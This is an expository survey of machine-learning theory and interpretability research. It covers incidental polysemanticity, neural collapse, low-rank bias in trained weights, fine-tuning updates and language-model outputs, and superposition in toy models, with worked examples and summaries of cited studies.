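Even if training favors the neuron basis, a neuron may still be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, but Lecomte and colleagues (2023) described another cause, which can operate even when there are more than enough neurons for all the features. They call the result incidental polysemanticity.

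The model is a small autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input from a hidden layer. Each input contains a single feature, and the loss includes an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Random initial weights spread each feature over many neurons. During training, the reconstruction loss makes each of a feature's weights grow in proportion to the weight's current size, while the penalty reduces all of them at the same constant rate, so large weights outgrow small ones.

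Suppose a feature has weights w = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) on three neurons. Each weight changes at the rate awⱼ − λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty and a is the growth rate from reconstruction. Once the overall length of w has settled, a must equal λ times the L1 norm of w divided by its squared L2 norm. A weight then grows only if it exceeds

‖w‖₂² / ‖w‖₁ = 0.77 / 1.5 ≈ 0.51.

So the weight of 0.6 grows and the other two shrink until the feature occupies only the neuron where its weight happened to be largest at the start.

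Training assigns each feature to a neuron almost independently of the others, so two features sometimes end up on the same neuron. If both have positive weights there, each one also activates the other's output, and the resulting error tends to separate them. If one weight is positive and the other negative, the interference at the output is negative and the output ReLU removes it, so nothing separates the features and both stay on that neuron.

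With m neurons, n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The two features in a pair are assigned to the same neuron with probability 1/m, and half of the pairs that share a neuron have opposite signs. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this gives an expected 2.5 or so opposite-sign pairs that permanently share a neuron, although about 900 neurons represent nothing. With 10,000 neurons, the expected number is still about 0.25.

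The penalty in this model is explicit, though Lecomte and colleagues found that some kinds of noise in the hidden activations can have a similar effect. The penalty makes activations so sparse that every input activates just one neuron. Yet a researcher who looked at a shared neuron would find two unrelated features, and could easily conclude that the network had run out of dimensions.

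## Neural collapse in classifiers and language models

If training continues long enough, the last layer of an image classifier ends up with nearly the same activation vector for every training image of a class, and the vectors for different classes spread out symmetrically. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this pattern neural collapse.

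### The four properties

A classifier's last layer turns an activation vector h into one score per class, called a logit. To get the logit, it multiplies h by that class's weight vector and adds a constant. Papyan and colleagues averaged h over the training images of each class and subtracted the overall average. They found that four things happen as training continues:

1. The activations for each class converge to their class mean.
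2. The class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. This arrangement is called a simplex.
3. The weight vector for each class becomes proportional to its class mean.
4. The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to h.

With three classes, the simplex is an equilateral triangle, and with four it is a regular tetrahedron. K classes need K − 1 dimensions because the centered means sum to zero, so the last one is determined by the others. The zero sum also fixes the angle between any two means. If all K means have length 1 and any two have cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. Setting this to zero gives c = −1/(K − 1), which is an angle of about 96 degrees for ten classes and almost exactly 90 degrees for 1,000.

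The matrix of centered class means then has K − 1 equal nonzero singular values, so its effective rank is K − 1. That is low for a layer with hundreds of units, but it is the highest rank that K centered means can have.

The fourth property follows from the second and third. The squared distance from h to a class mean μ is ‖h‖² − 2μ·h + ‖μ‖². If all the means have the same length, the nearest mean is the one with the largest μ·h, and its class also has the largest logit. Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two properties imply the other two if the final weights are optimal for the features, in either the least-squares or the maximum-margin sense.

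They trained 480 networks across three architectures and seven datasets, which ranged from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Training ran for 300 or 350 passes over the data, well beyond the point where the networks classified nearly all training images correctly. After that point, the variation within classes kept shrinking and the angles became more equal. Test accuracy rose by a median of about 0.35 percentage points, but it fell for two of the three ImageNet networks. All the networks used weight decay, so these experiments alone don't show that collapse is an implicit bias.

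### The unconstrained features model

Most proofs of neural collapse use the unconstrained features model, which leaves out everything before the last layer. It treats the last-layer activations as free parameters and trains them together with the final weights. The justification is that a large network can map its training images to almost any activations.

With weight decay on both the activations and the weights, the first property takes one step to prove. Fix the final weights W. Every image of class c then has the same problem to solve, which is to choose the h that minimizes

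loss(Wh, c) + (λ/2)‖h‖².

The loss is convex in h and the penalty is strictly convex, so there is only one solution, and all images of the class must have the same activation vector. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) reviews earlier proofs that the symmetric arrangement is also optimal and that the model has no bad local minima.

Neural collapse doesn't require weight decay. Ji and colleagues (2022) proved that gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss alone converges in direction to a KKT point of a margin problem. Collapse is the only global optimum of that problem, and every other critical point is a saddle.

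This model does not include the images, so it predicts the same collapse for random labels as for correct ones. Collapse is therefore not evidence that a network has found meaningful classes.

### Why depth favors fewer dimensions

These proofs assume that only one weight matrix follows the free activations. Researchers have also observed collapse in earlier layers, which led theorists to add more matrices to the model. In this deeper model, collapse is usually no longer the best solution.

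Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis explain why for linear layers trained without weight decay. Suppose the matrix of logits is a product W_L ⋯ W₁H, where H contains the free activations. Scale every matrix in the product to Frobenius norm 1. If a matrix has r equal singular values, each of them is 1/√r. Multiplying L + 1 such matrices with matching directions gives r singular values of r^(−(L+1)/2), and the product has norm

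r^(−L/2).

A low-rank product therefore keeps more of its norm, and the advantage grows exponentially with depth. With ten classes and L = 4, the collapsed solution has rank 9 and a logit norm of 1/81, while a rank-2 solution has a logit norm of 1/4, about 20 times as large.

A larger norm helps only if the classes remain separable. In two dimensions, ten classes can form a regular polygon, with neighbors 36 degrees apart. The polygon's margin is about 12 times smaller than the simplex's at the same logit norm, but its logit norm is about 20 times larger, so its margin is about 1.6 times larger overall.

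The identity for weight decay on several factors gives the penalty for each arrangement at any depth. The table shows the squared norm that each matrix must have for ten classes to reach a margin of 1, with one example per class. In the second arrangement, the classes form five pairs, and each pair has its own axis with one class at each end. The number of matrices includes H, so five matrices correspond to L = 4.

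| Arrangement | Dimensions | 2 matrices | 3 matrices | 5 matrices | 10 matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex (collapse) | 9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Five opposite pairs | 5 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Regular polygon | 2 | 52.4 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 3.8 |

Collapse has the lowest penalty of the three arrangements only when the model has two matrices, as the original does. As the number of matrices grows, the penalty for each arrangement approaches its number of dimensions.

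Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis used the paired arrangement to prove that collapse is not globally optimal when L = 2 and there are at least six classes, or when L is at least 3 and there are at least four classes. It remains a local optimum, so training can end there. They also proved that, in the limit of infinite depth, the regular polygon is best among solutions that meet certain symmetry conditions. One dimension would not be enough, because three or more classes can't have distinct vectors of equal length on a line.

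### Low-rank solutions with weight decay

Súkeník and colleagues had already found a similar effect with weight decay, ReLU layers and the squared loss. Their model has no constant terms, so under collapse the K class means are orthogonal and form a matrix of rank K. They proved that another solution has a lower loss than the collapsed one when L = 3 and there are at least ten classes, or when L is at least 4 and there are at least six classes.

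In that solution, each class uses a different pair of directions from a shared set. Five directions form ten pairs, enough for ten classes. In the middle layers, one class has activations proportional to (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), another has (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The class means have rank 5 instead of 10, so passing them through several layers requires a smaller total weight norm.

The last ReLU layer then separates the classes again. It has one unit for each pair, with weight −1 on the two directions in the pair and +1 on the other three. The unit's input is −2 for its own class, 0 for classes that share one direction with it, and 2 for the three classes that share neither. After the ReLU, the unit is active only for those last three classes. The ten resulting vectors are linearly independent, so the output layer can give each class its own score.

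This is a sparse code in the sense of the dictionary hypothesis, in which a few shared directions combine to represent each class. The number of directions grows much more slowly than the number of classes. For example, 46 directions are enough for 1,035 classes, with each class using only two. A pressure toward low rank produces this sparse code, even though the loss has no term for sparsity.

But low rank doesn't always lead to a sparse code. The classes of the regular polygon lie in two dimensions, and most have nonzero coordinates in both. Súkeník and colleagues proved that their solution is better than collapse, but not that it is the best one. When they trained the simplified model with ten classes and L = 4, the middle layers had ranks from 5 to 8, and only a few runs reached the paired solution.

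They then trained a convolutional network followed by five fully connected layers, with ordinary weight decay. The class means in the third of these layers had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on handwritten digits. One run on digits found the paired solution. However, the weight decay on CIFAR-10 was 0.08, compared with the 0.0005 that Papyan and colleagues used. With weaker decay or wider layers, training often ended in ordinary collapse, even though ordinary collapse has a higher loss.

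The first property holds in all these cases, even though depth changes how the classes are arranged. Súkeník and colleagues proved that every optimal solution gives all images of the same class a single activation vector in the last layer, and all their experiments showed the same.

### Why wide networks still collapse

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the result on weight decay to the cross-entropy loss. They argued that collapse appears often in practice, even if it is not the best solution in a deep model, because collapsed solutions are more common in the loss landscape than the alternatives.

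Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis add an explanation based on the start of training. Small initial weights give each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K. The gradient with respect to the logits is then the matrix of correct labels minus 1/K in every entry, which has the form of a simplex. Before this gradient changes the logits, it passes through the random matrices of the other layers, which can distort it.

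In a wide network, the distortion is small. The cosine between two random vectors with d entries is typically about 1/√d, or 0.1 for a width of 100 and 0.01 for a width of 10,000. The rows and columns of wide random matrices are therefore nearly at right angles, so the simplex pattern passes through almost unchanged and all K − 1 singular values of the logit matrix start to grow at nearly the same rate.

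As in deep matrix factorization, larger singular values outgrow smaller ones, which makes collapse unstable while the logits are small. But if the singular values are almost equal, the logits may become large enough for collapse to be stable before the differences between them grow enough to matter. The proof covers only the very start of training, in the limit of infinite width and tiny initial weights, so the rest of this account relies on a more specialized model and on experiments.

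In those experiments, a convolutional network with several ReLU layers at the end learned to classify digits or CIFAR-10 images. Adding layers lowered the effective rank of the average logits, and widening the layers generally raised it. The effect of depth was weaker on CIFAR-10. Among 45 networks trained on digits, those with a lower effective rank tended to generalize worse. This fits the calculation above, in which the low-rank solution gains its margin from larger logits while the angles between classes shrink.

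Skip connections may also help preserve collapse. They add a block's input to its output, so activations can pass through many blocks without losing norm. Most of the networks that Papyan and colleagues trained had skip connections, and the architecture without them, VGG, showed the weakest collapse. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) later related deep ResNets and transformers to the unconstrained features model and proved that collapse is globally optimal in these architectures with weight decay. The low-rank results for plain stacks of layers therefore don't apply directly to transformers, which have skip connections around every attention and MLP layer.

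### Next-token prediction as classification

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each possible next token, but it can't collapse completely and still predict well. Complete collapse would give every context that comes before "Paris" the same last activation vector. Because the output layer computes its probabilities from that vector alone, the model would then make the same prediction after "The capital of France is" and "Next summer we are flying to". "Paris" can follow both phrases, but after the second the model should also give plenty of probability to other destinations.

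The vocabulary is also too large for a simplex, since 25,000 tokens would need 24,999 dimensions, many times more than most language models have. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) measured the variation within each next-token class in language models and found only partial collapse.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured how much of the variation in activations remains within these classes. He ran 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on Wikipedia text and grouped the activations of the second-to-last layer by the next token. The main measurements covered about 500 frequent tokens, which he clustered into ten categories. The total variance is then exactly the sum of the variance between contexts with the same next token, between tokens in the same category, and between categories.

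| Model | Within one token | Between tokens in a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia, 6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

The first column would be 0 percent under complete collapse, but it was between 79 and 91 percent in every model except GPT-2 XL, whose token averages lie almost along a single line. The percentage showed no consistent trend with model size and stayed about the same in the models that Abrahao remeasured with around 25,000 tokens. These figures come from one layer before the output, so the classes could be somewhat tighter in the final layer.

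Language models also follow a different course during training than image classifiers. In Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first thousand steps and later fell to about 6 percent, then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. The share within single tokens was lowest near the early peak, at about 67 percent, and later rose above 83 percent. OLMo-2, a model from another family, followed a similar course and met three of the four criteria Abrahao had fixed in advance.

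He also found a flaw in a common test for the simplex. Once the means are centered and have equal lengths, their average cosine is −1/(K − 1) for any arrangement, by the same calculation that gives the simplex angle. He had mistaken this average for evidence of collapse in an earlier version of his work. Papyan and colleagues avoided the problem because they also measured how much the cosines varied between pairs.

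### What the proof forbids

Abrahao argues that predicting from context makes collapse impossible, but his proof covers a narrower case than his title suggests. It concerns a category with only two tokens, a and b. The output weights are the same for every context, so the model can change its preference between a and b only by moving the activation vector along the difference between their weight vectors. If that difference has length R, the variance of the activations in the category is at least

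16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R².

Here q̄ is the average probability of a within the category, and I is the information, in nats, that the context gives about which of the two tokens comes next.

Suppose the model's probability for a is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, and R is 2. The information is 0.37 nats, so the bound requires a variance of at least 0.37. The true minimum, which can be calculated in this case, is 1.21. The bound was also loose in trained models. Abrahao computed the variance of the difference between the two logits, which the proof bounds directly, for 286 pairs of tokens. The median was 21 times the required minimum.

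The bound applies to the category as a whole, not to the contexts of a single token. A model could satisfy it with two activation vectors, one before every a and another before every b, which would be complete collapse at the level of tokens. So the proof doesn't account for the 79 to 91 percent of variance within single tokens. The example of "Paris" shows that some of this variance is necessary, but it doesn't show how much.

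Abrahao's measurements point to the same gap. In four models, the averages for different tokens were more spread out in categories where context gave more information about the token. The correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.85 across all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. It also held when he used one model's estimates of the information to predict the spread in another. But the total variance within a category, most of which lies within single tokens, had no consistent relation to this information.

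The bound is only a conjecture for categories with more than two tokens. Abrahao estimates that it would be 10,000 to 100,000 times weaker for a category of 500 tokens than for a pair. He also interprets the variance within tokens as stored context. This is plausible, since later predictions depend on the same context, but he didn't test it by changing the activations or the training data.

### What collapse would leave for a dictionary

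Complete collapse would make the dictionary hypothesis trivially true in the last layer. A dictionary of the K class means would reproduce every training activation with a single active entry, and that entry would identify only the class. Two training photographs labeled "dog" would have the same activation vector, whatever the breed, pose or background. No dictionary could recover these properties from the last layer, although earlier layers might still represent them.

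Real classifiers keep more than this, especially on new images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that a network's activations may collapse on training images without collapsing the same way on test images. In several of their settings, stronger collapse on the training images went with worse performance on test images or on new tasks. One would expect worse transfer if the last layer had lost properties that the original labels didn't require.

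In language models, the next token explains only a small part of the variation in representations near the output, so the rest could encode many features of the context. The share of variance doesn't show whether a model represents that context with a few active features from a large dictionary or with a dense mixture in which every direction is active on every token, because both could produce the same share.

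## Measured rank of weights and updates in large models

The theorems on matrix factorization describe how training can concentrate a product of matrices in a few directions. In large language models, researchers have measured the rank of the trained weight matrices, the change that further training makes to them, and the matrix of a model's outputs. One of these can have low rank without the others. For example, adding a rank-16 update to a full-rank matrix generally leaves it full-rank, and a model can produce low-rank outputs even if none of its weight matrices has low rank.

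### The spectrum of a random matrix

Weight matrices start out random, so a measured rank means little without the value for a random matrix of the same shape. Suppose an m × n matrix has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, nearly all its singular values lie between

s|√m − √n| and s(√m + √n),

and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives their distribution over this range. For a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix with s = 0.02, the limits are 0.64 and 1.92.

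The law implies that a large square random matrix has an effective rank of about 80 percent of its full rank and a stable rank of 25 percent. A trained 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with an effective rank of 800 is therefore no closer to low rank than a random one.

Training can push a few singular values above the upper limit as outliers. It can also produce a heavy tail, in which large singular values become rarer roughly as a power law instead of stopping at the limit.

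An outlier singular value indicates learned structure, but weak structure may not produce one. By a standard result in random matrix theory, adding a rank-one matrix to a large square random matrix whose largest singular value has been scaled to 2 produces an outlier only if the added matrix's singular value is greater than 1.

### Spectra of trained weights

Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, trained 1-billion-parameter models with the architecture of OLMo 2, an open family of language models. At initialization the spectra followed the Marchenko–Pastur law. After 20 billion tokens, the spectra of the attention heads had developed power-law tails. From 100 billion tokens on, they also had outliers and several narrow peaks, which fit neither the Marchenko–Pastur law nor a power law. The same peaks appeared in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The spectra of MLP matrices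 stayed closer to a random bulk with a power-law tail.

Effective rank fell unevenly, and at around 100 billion tokens many layers had a much lower effective rank than the rest. Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, also found differences between layers in eleven GPT-2-style models for several languages. Effective rank dropped in the last few layers, most clearly in the matrices that write to the residual stream.

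Garbers and Oh then tested whether these spectra help a model learn. They gave a new model random initial weights with roughly the scales and singular values of trained ones. Its final validation perplexity was 21.93, compared with 21.68 from standard initial weights. They ran each version only once, but the result suggests that the singular values alone contain little of what a model has learned, and that the directions matter more.

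Yunis and colleagues (2024) tracked singular values and vectors through training. According to *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026), they observed that weight decay strengthens an implicit low-rank bias across diverse architectures. Borodin and colleagues cite them, among others, for the findings that effective rank falls consistently during training and is lower in solutions that generalize better.

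*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes similar experiments on small models, in which neither grokking nor low-rank weights occurred without sufficient weight decay. The singular vectors of consecutive layers also did not align, although theories of deep linear networks commonly assume that they do. The balance condition behind the growth equation for singular values implies this alignment, so the equation may not explain why nonlinear networks reach low rank.

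### Large and small singular values

Borodin and colleagues cite Staats and colleagues (2024) among those who use the Marchenko–Pastur law to separate a largely random bulk from the top components, which encode what the model has learned. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) confirm that the top components matter by deleting the top 1 percent of singular directions from selected layers of four models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. On five reasoning benchmarks, the models kept between 42 and 89 percent of their original scores. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, deleting the top directions lowered scores more than the average of five controls with random directions and matched singular values.

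That doesn't make the small singular values noise. The effect of a direction depends on the inputs as well as on its singular value, because

Wx = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ·x) uᵢ.

Suppose a matrix has singular values 10 and 1, and a typical input has components 0.1 and 5 along the corresponding input directions. The output has components 1 and 5, so the smaller singular value accounts for 96 percent of the output's squared length.

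Compression experiments show that this happens in practice. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) compressed a 124-million-parameter model to about 70 percent of its size. Dropping the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.036, while a method that also used activation statistics raised it by 0.020. Borodin and colleagues also cite Yin and colleagues (2024), who found that small singular values helped preserve performance on difficult tasks.

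### How weight decay lowers rank

Attention has a part where the factorization theorem applies almost directly. A head compares the tokens xᵢ and xⱼ by the score

xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ,

up to a constant, where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. The score depends only on their product, and weight decay on two factors acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on the product. The same holds for the value and output matrices. Andriianov and colleagues credit Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) with showing that weight decay can make both products low-rank in this way.

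Two features of current models weaken the argument. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which insert a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ that depends on the distance between tokens, so there is no single product. AdamW's separate decay step also isn't equivalent to an L2 penalty, as the earlier calculation for two-factor coefficients showed.

In small transformers, training with weight decay can leave a query matrix nearly rank one. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes models trained on Dyck sequences, which are strings of balanced brackets. At the start, the three largest singular values of the query matrix were 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. After 20,000 steps of one run with weight decay, the largest was 1.24 and the second was below 0.001. Without weight decay, the leading values stayed nearly equal. The gap was still small when the models began to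 generalize and widened long afterward, so a nearly rank-one query matrix can't have caused the generalization.

The singular values of key-query products are also concentrated in large models. Shihab and colleagues measured the participation ratio (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴, which equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. At a fixed distance between tokens, the median for each of the four models was between 5.5 and 7.4. The product of two random matrices would give about 120 with 128 dimensions per head, as in Llama-3.1-8B. However, they selected layers with unusually heavy tails, so other layers are probably less concentrated. They also had no versions of the models trained without weight decay, so the cause is still unknown.

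Weight decay can lower the rank of other matrices through the gradients, by an argument that Galanti and colleagues developed for stochastic gradient descent. In a fully connected layer, each input vector in the batch contributes a rank-one term to the gradient, so the gradient's rank is at most the number of vectors, B. Each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay, and adds a multiple of the new gradient. After k steps, the matrix is therefore

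(1 − ηλ)ᵏ × (old weights) + (a matrix of rank at most kB).

With ηλ = 0.1 and B = 1, the old weights shrink to 1 percent of their size in 44 steps. If the overall size of the weights stays steady, the matrix is then within about 1 percent of a rank-44 matrix.

This bound is far too loose for large language models. Each batch in Andriianov and colleagues' experiments contained 131,072 tokens, so a single gradient could already have full rank. The decay is also slow. At the step size of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1 that Garbers and Oh used, the old weights would need about 150,000 steps to shrink to 1 percent of their original size, but the runs lasted only 90,000 steps.

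### What an explicit penalty reveals

One way to judge the strength of the implicit bias is to add an explicit penalty on rank and see how much difference the penalty makes. Andriianov and colleagues did this with a nuclear-norm version of weight decay. Ordinary decay multiplies every singular value by the same factor, so by itself it doesn't change the effective rank. Their version subtracts approximately the same amount from each. If the singular values are 10 and 1, halving them gives 5 and 0.5, which keeps the ratio at 10 to 1, while subtracting 0.5 gives 9.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 19 to 1.

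In a 257-million-parameter model trained with Adam on about 5 billion tokens, a decay penalty of strength 0.7 cut the mean effective rank of the weight matrices by a factor of 2.17 and raised validation loss by 1.10 percent, compared with no decay. The mean excluded the token embeddings and output layer, whose ranks the penalty hardly changed.

In a model trained with a slightly stronger penalty, truncating the matrices to their effective rank preserved quality, but truncating them further sharply degraded it. Stable rank didn't predict this threshold, because a single dominant singular value can keep stable rank near 1.

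The penalty halved the effective rank while raising the loss by only 1.10 percent, so ordinary training stops far from the lowest rank available at nearly the same loss. This suggests that Adam's implicit bias toward low rank is not strong, because a strong bias would already have removed most of the directions that barely affect the loss. The comparison is not exact, since implicit bias strictly concerns solutions with equal loss.

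Models trained with ordinary weight decay are less compressible than models trained with the nuclear-norm penalty. At 500 million parameters, with loss allowed to rise by 4 percent, compression could shrink models trained with the penalty by a factor of 1.89 and models trained with ordinary weight decay by a factor of 1.14.

The low-rank solution also differs from the ordinary one with its unneeded directions removed. When Andriianov and colleagues applied the penalty for 1,000 steps to a 124-million-parameter model already trained with standard decay, effective rank fell by only 15.9 percent and the loss rose by 2.46 percent. Longer fine-tuning might do better, but the original training seems to have produced a solution that uses many directions.

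They found the same weakness in a small classifier trained on 3,000 images of handwritten digits, with 60 percent of the labels replaced at random. Test accuracy was 45.7 percent without weight decay, 45.8 percent with ordinary weight decay and 63.6 percent with the nuclear-norm penalty. Neither the implicit bias nor ordinary weight decay kept the network from memorizing wrong labels, but the penalty's stronger preference for low rank helped.

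*Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary pretraining with five methods that restrict rank to save memory, using language models with 60 to 350 million parameters. The table gives validation perplexity for the largest models, where the restricted rank was 256.

| Method | What has restricted rank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 19.43 |
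| CoLA | Each layer's two factors, with a nonlinearity between them | 19.58 |
| SLTrain | The weights, apart from a sparse part | 20.64 |
| GaLore | The gradient used for each update | 19.87 |
| Fira | Adam's running averages, but not the update | 17.40 |
| ReLoRA | Each round of updates | 29.99 |

Ordinary training produced the highest effective and stable rank of all the methods, yet CoLA's perplexity was within 1 percent of that of ordinary training. So a model of this size can do nearly as well with fewer directions, but ordinary training doesn't find such a solution by itself. This comparison is less direct than the one with an explicit penalty, because these are single runs and CoLA's extra nonlinearity makes it a different architecture.

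### Adam and Muon

Muon seems to weaken the bias toward low rank, as expected from its equalized updates. Andriianov and colleagues trained models with several optimizers, using the same ordinary weight decay coefficient of 0.1. Muon and SOAP, which also takes the matrix structure of the weights into account, produced higher effective ranks than the other optimizers, whose results were similar. The same coefficient doesn't guarantee equally strong decay, since the effect also depends on the step size.

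With Muon, the nuclear-norm penalty could not lower the rank substantially without raising the loss steeply, whereas Lion, which updates each weight separately, behaved much like Adam. The penalty and Muon may work against each other. Andriianov and colleagues subtracted the same amount from every singular value using the same matrix iteration that Muon uses to equalize the singular values of its updates.

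A trained model's rank therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the data and architecture. Developers report strong results with Muon, so low-rank weights don't seem necessary for a good language model.

### The change made by further training

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method for fine-tuning large models, freezes a weight matrix W and trains only an update BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million. It can work well if some low-rank update is good enough for the new task, even though unrestricted training may produce an update of much higher rank.

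Borodin and colleagues measured unrestricted updates by continuing to pretrain OLMo 2 models on 10 to 20 billion tokens of specialized text, such as mathematics, and computing the difference between the new and old weights. They then removed the smallest singular values of this difference and tested the models on grade-school math problems.

| Model | Effect of removing singular values from the update |
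|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Removing 30% lowers accuracy by about 10% in relative terms |
| 7 billion | No measurable loss up to 50%, pronounced loss beyond 80% |
| 13 billion | No measurable loss up to 70%, pronounced loss beyond 90% |

Larger models had more redundant updates, but none of these updates was as low-rank as a typical adapter. Keeping 30 percent of the singular values of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would leave about 1,230, compared with 16 in the LoRA example. LoRA could still work on the same data, because truncation cuts down an update that full training produced, while LoRA can look for the best update within its rank limit. Also, 10 billion tokens is far more than most fine-tuning uses.

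ReLoRA repeatedly trains a low-rank adapter, merges it into the weights and starts another, so the total change can have a high rank. It still performed worst in the comparison by Shivagunde and colleagues, with by far the highest perplexity. However, they trained it only through adapters and left out the initial phase of full-rank training, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

The updates changed the singular vectors much more than the singular values. When Borodin and colleagues put the original singular values back into the adapted matrices, the quality of the model didn't change. Comparing only the singular values before and after would therefore have missed most of what the models learned.

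They also found that the updates were partly sparse across attention heads. They ranked heads by how much more each changed during math training than during training on ordinary text. They could reset up to 60 percent of the heads to their earlier state without a significant loss of quality. Resetting about 15 percent improved the 7-billion-parameter model's math accuracy by up to 4 percent.

Sparsity and low rank are independent properties of an update, so a small number of changed parameters is not evidence of low rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix affects 0.1 percent of its parameters, but the update can have rank 1,000.

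### Low-rank outputs

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied a model's outputs without looking at its weights. They built a matrix with a row for each opening piece of text, or history, and a column for each pairing of a possible continuation, or future, with a candidate for the token after it. Each entry is the log-probability of that token after the history and the future, minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary.

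With only the empty future, the architecture limits the rank. The output layer multiplies an activation vector by a fixed matrix, so the rank can't be much higher than the dimension of that vector. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. It doesn't apply with many futures, because the model processes each combination of history and future separately and can give each one a different activation vector.

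Golowich and colleagues used up to 10,000 histories and as many futures, with 50 likely tokens for each future. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α about 0.536 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 0.374 for an untrained 1-billion-parameter one. Most of the other trained models also had exponents slightly above 0.5.

An exponent of 0.5 is a threshold because the squared singular values are proportional to i^(−2α), and their sum stays finite as the matrix grows only if α is greater than 0.5. When α is above 0.5, a fixed number of directions can capture any given share below 100 percent of the squared norm, however large the matrix becomes. When α is below 0.5, the number needed grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. The table shows what exact power laws with these two exponents would give for the first 500 directions.

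| Number of singular values | Share of squared norm, α = 0.536 | Share of squared norm, α = 0.374 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 76% | 42% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 12% |
| Unlimited | 39% | 0% |

The trained and untrained models differ greatly, but an unlimited matrix with α = 0.536 is only loosely "low rank", since capturing 90 percent of its squared norm would take about 40 trillion directions. The conclusion about unlimited matrices is also sensitive to small changes in the exponent, and a value of 0.49 would reverse it. However, Golowich and colleagues found nearly the same exponent in smaller and larger parts of the matrix, which makes the extrapolation more plausible.

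They also measured how well low-rank matrices reproduce the model's probabilities, which matters more in practice than the squared norm. The error fell roughly as a power law in the rank and followed a similar curve as the matrix grew.

The low-rank structure can be used to generate text. Golowich and colleagues expressed a model's outputs for a target prompt as a weighted sum of its outputs for other prompts made of randomly shuffled tokens. They then generated a continuation of the target prompt by querying the model only on the shuffled prompts and combining the outputs with the same weights. The resulting probabilities were closer to the model's true ones than those of an earlier training checkpoint, and the texts generally reflected the content of the target prompt. However, finding the weights required queries that included the target prompt.

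This low rank comes from training. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early in pretraining and then rose slowly toward its final value. Golowich and colleagues leave open why this happens. The theorems on matrix factorization don't explain it, because they concern products of weight matrices, while a nonlinear network computes every entry of the matrix approximated here.

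## Low rank and superposition

A bias toward low rank seems to work against superposition. Low-rank training keeps only the strongest directions of a matrix, whereas superposition fits more features into a layer than it has dimensions. A rare feature adds little to the total variance of the activations, so a low-rank bias might remove it.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a small network that compresses a list of feature values f and then reconstructs it:

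h = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The first step applies the dictionary formula to a known code. The list f has d entries and h has only m, and column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error of f′, with each feature weighted by its importance.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and the solution depended on how sparse the features were. When all the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped only the least important one. At 90 percent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

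Without the ReLU, sharing dimensions doesn't help. If the features are independent and equally important, the squared error of the linear model is proportional to

Σᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The first sum is the loss from features that W leaves out, and the second is the loss from interference between features that W stores. Keeping two perpendicular features gives a loss of 3, while a pentagon of unit vectors gives 7.5. Shrinking the pentagon lowers its loss to 3, but no further, because WᵀW has rank 2 and cannot come closer to the 5 × 5 identity matrix. When the features differ in importance, the linear model keeps the two most important.

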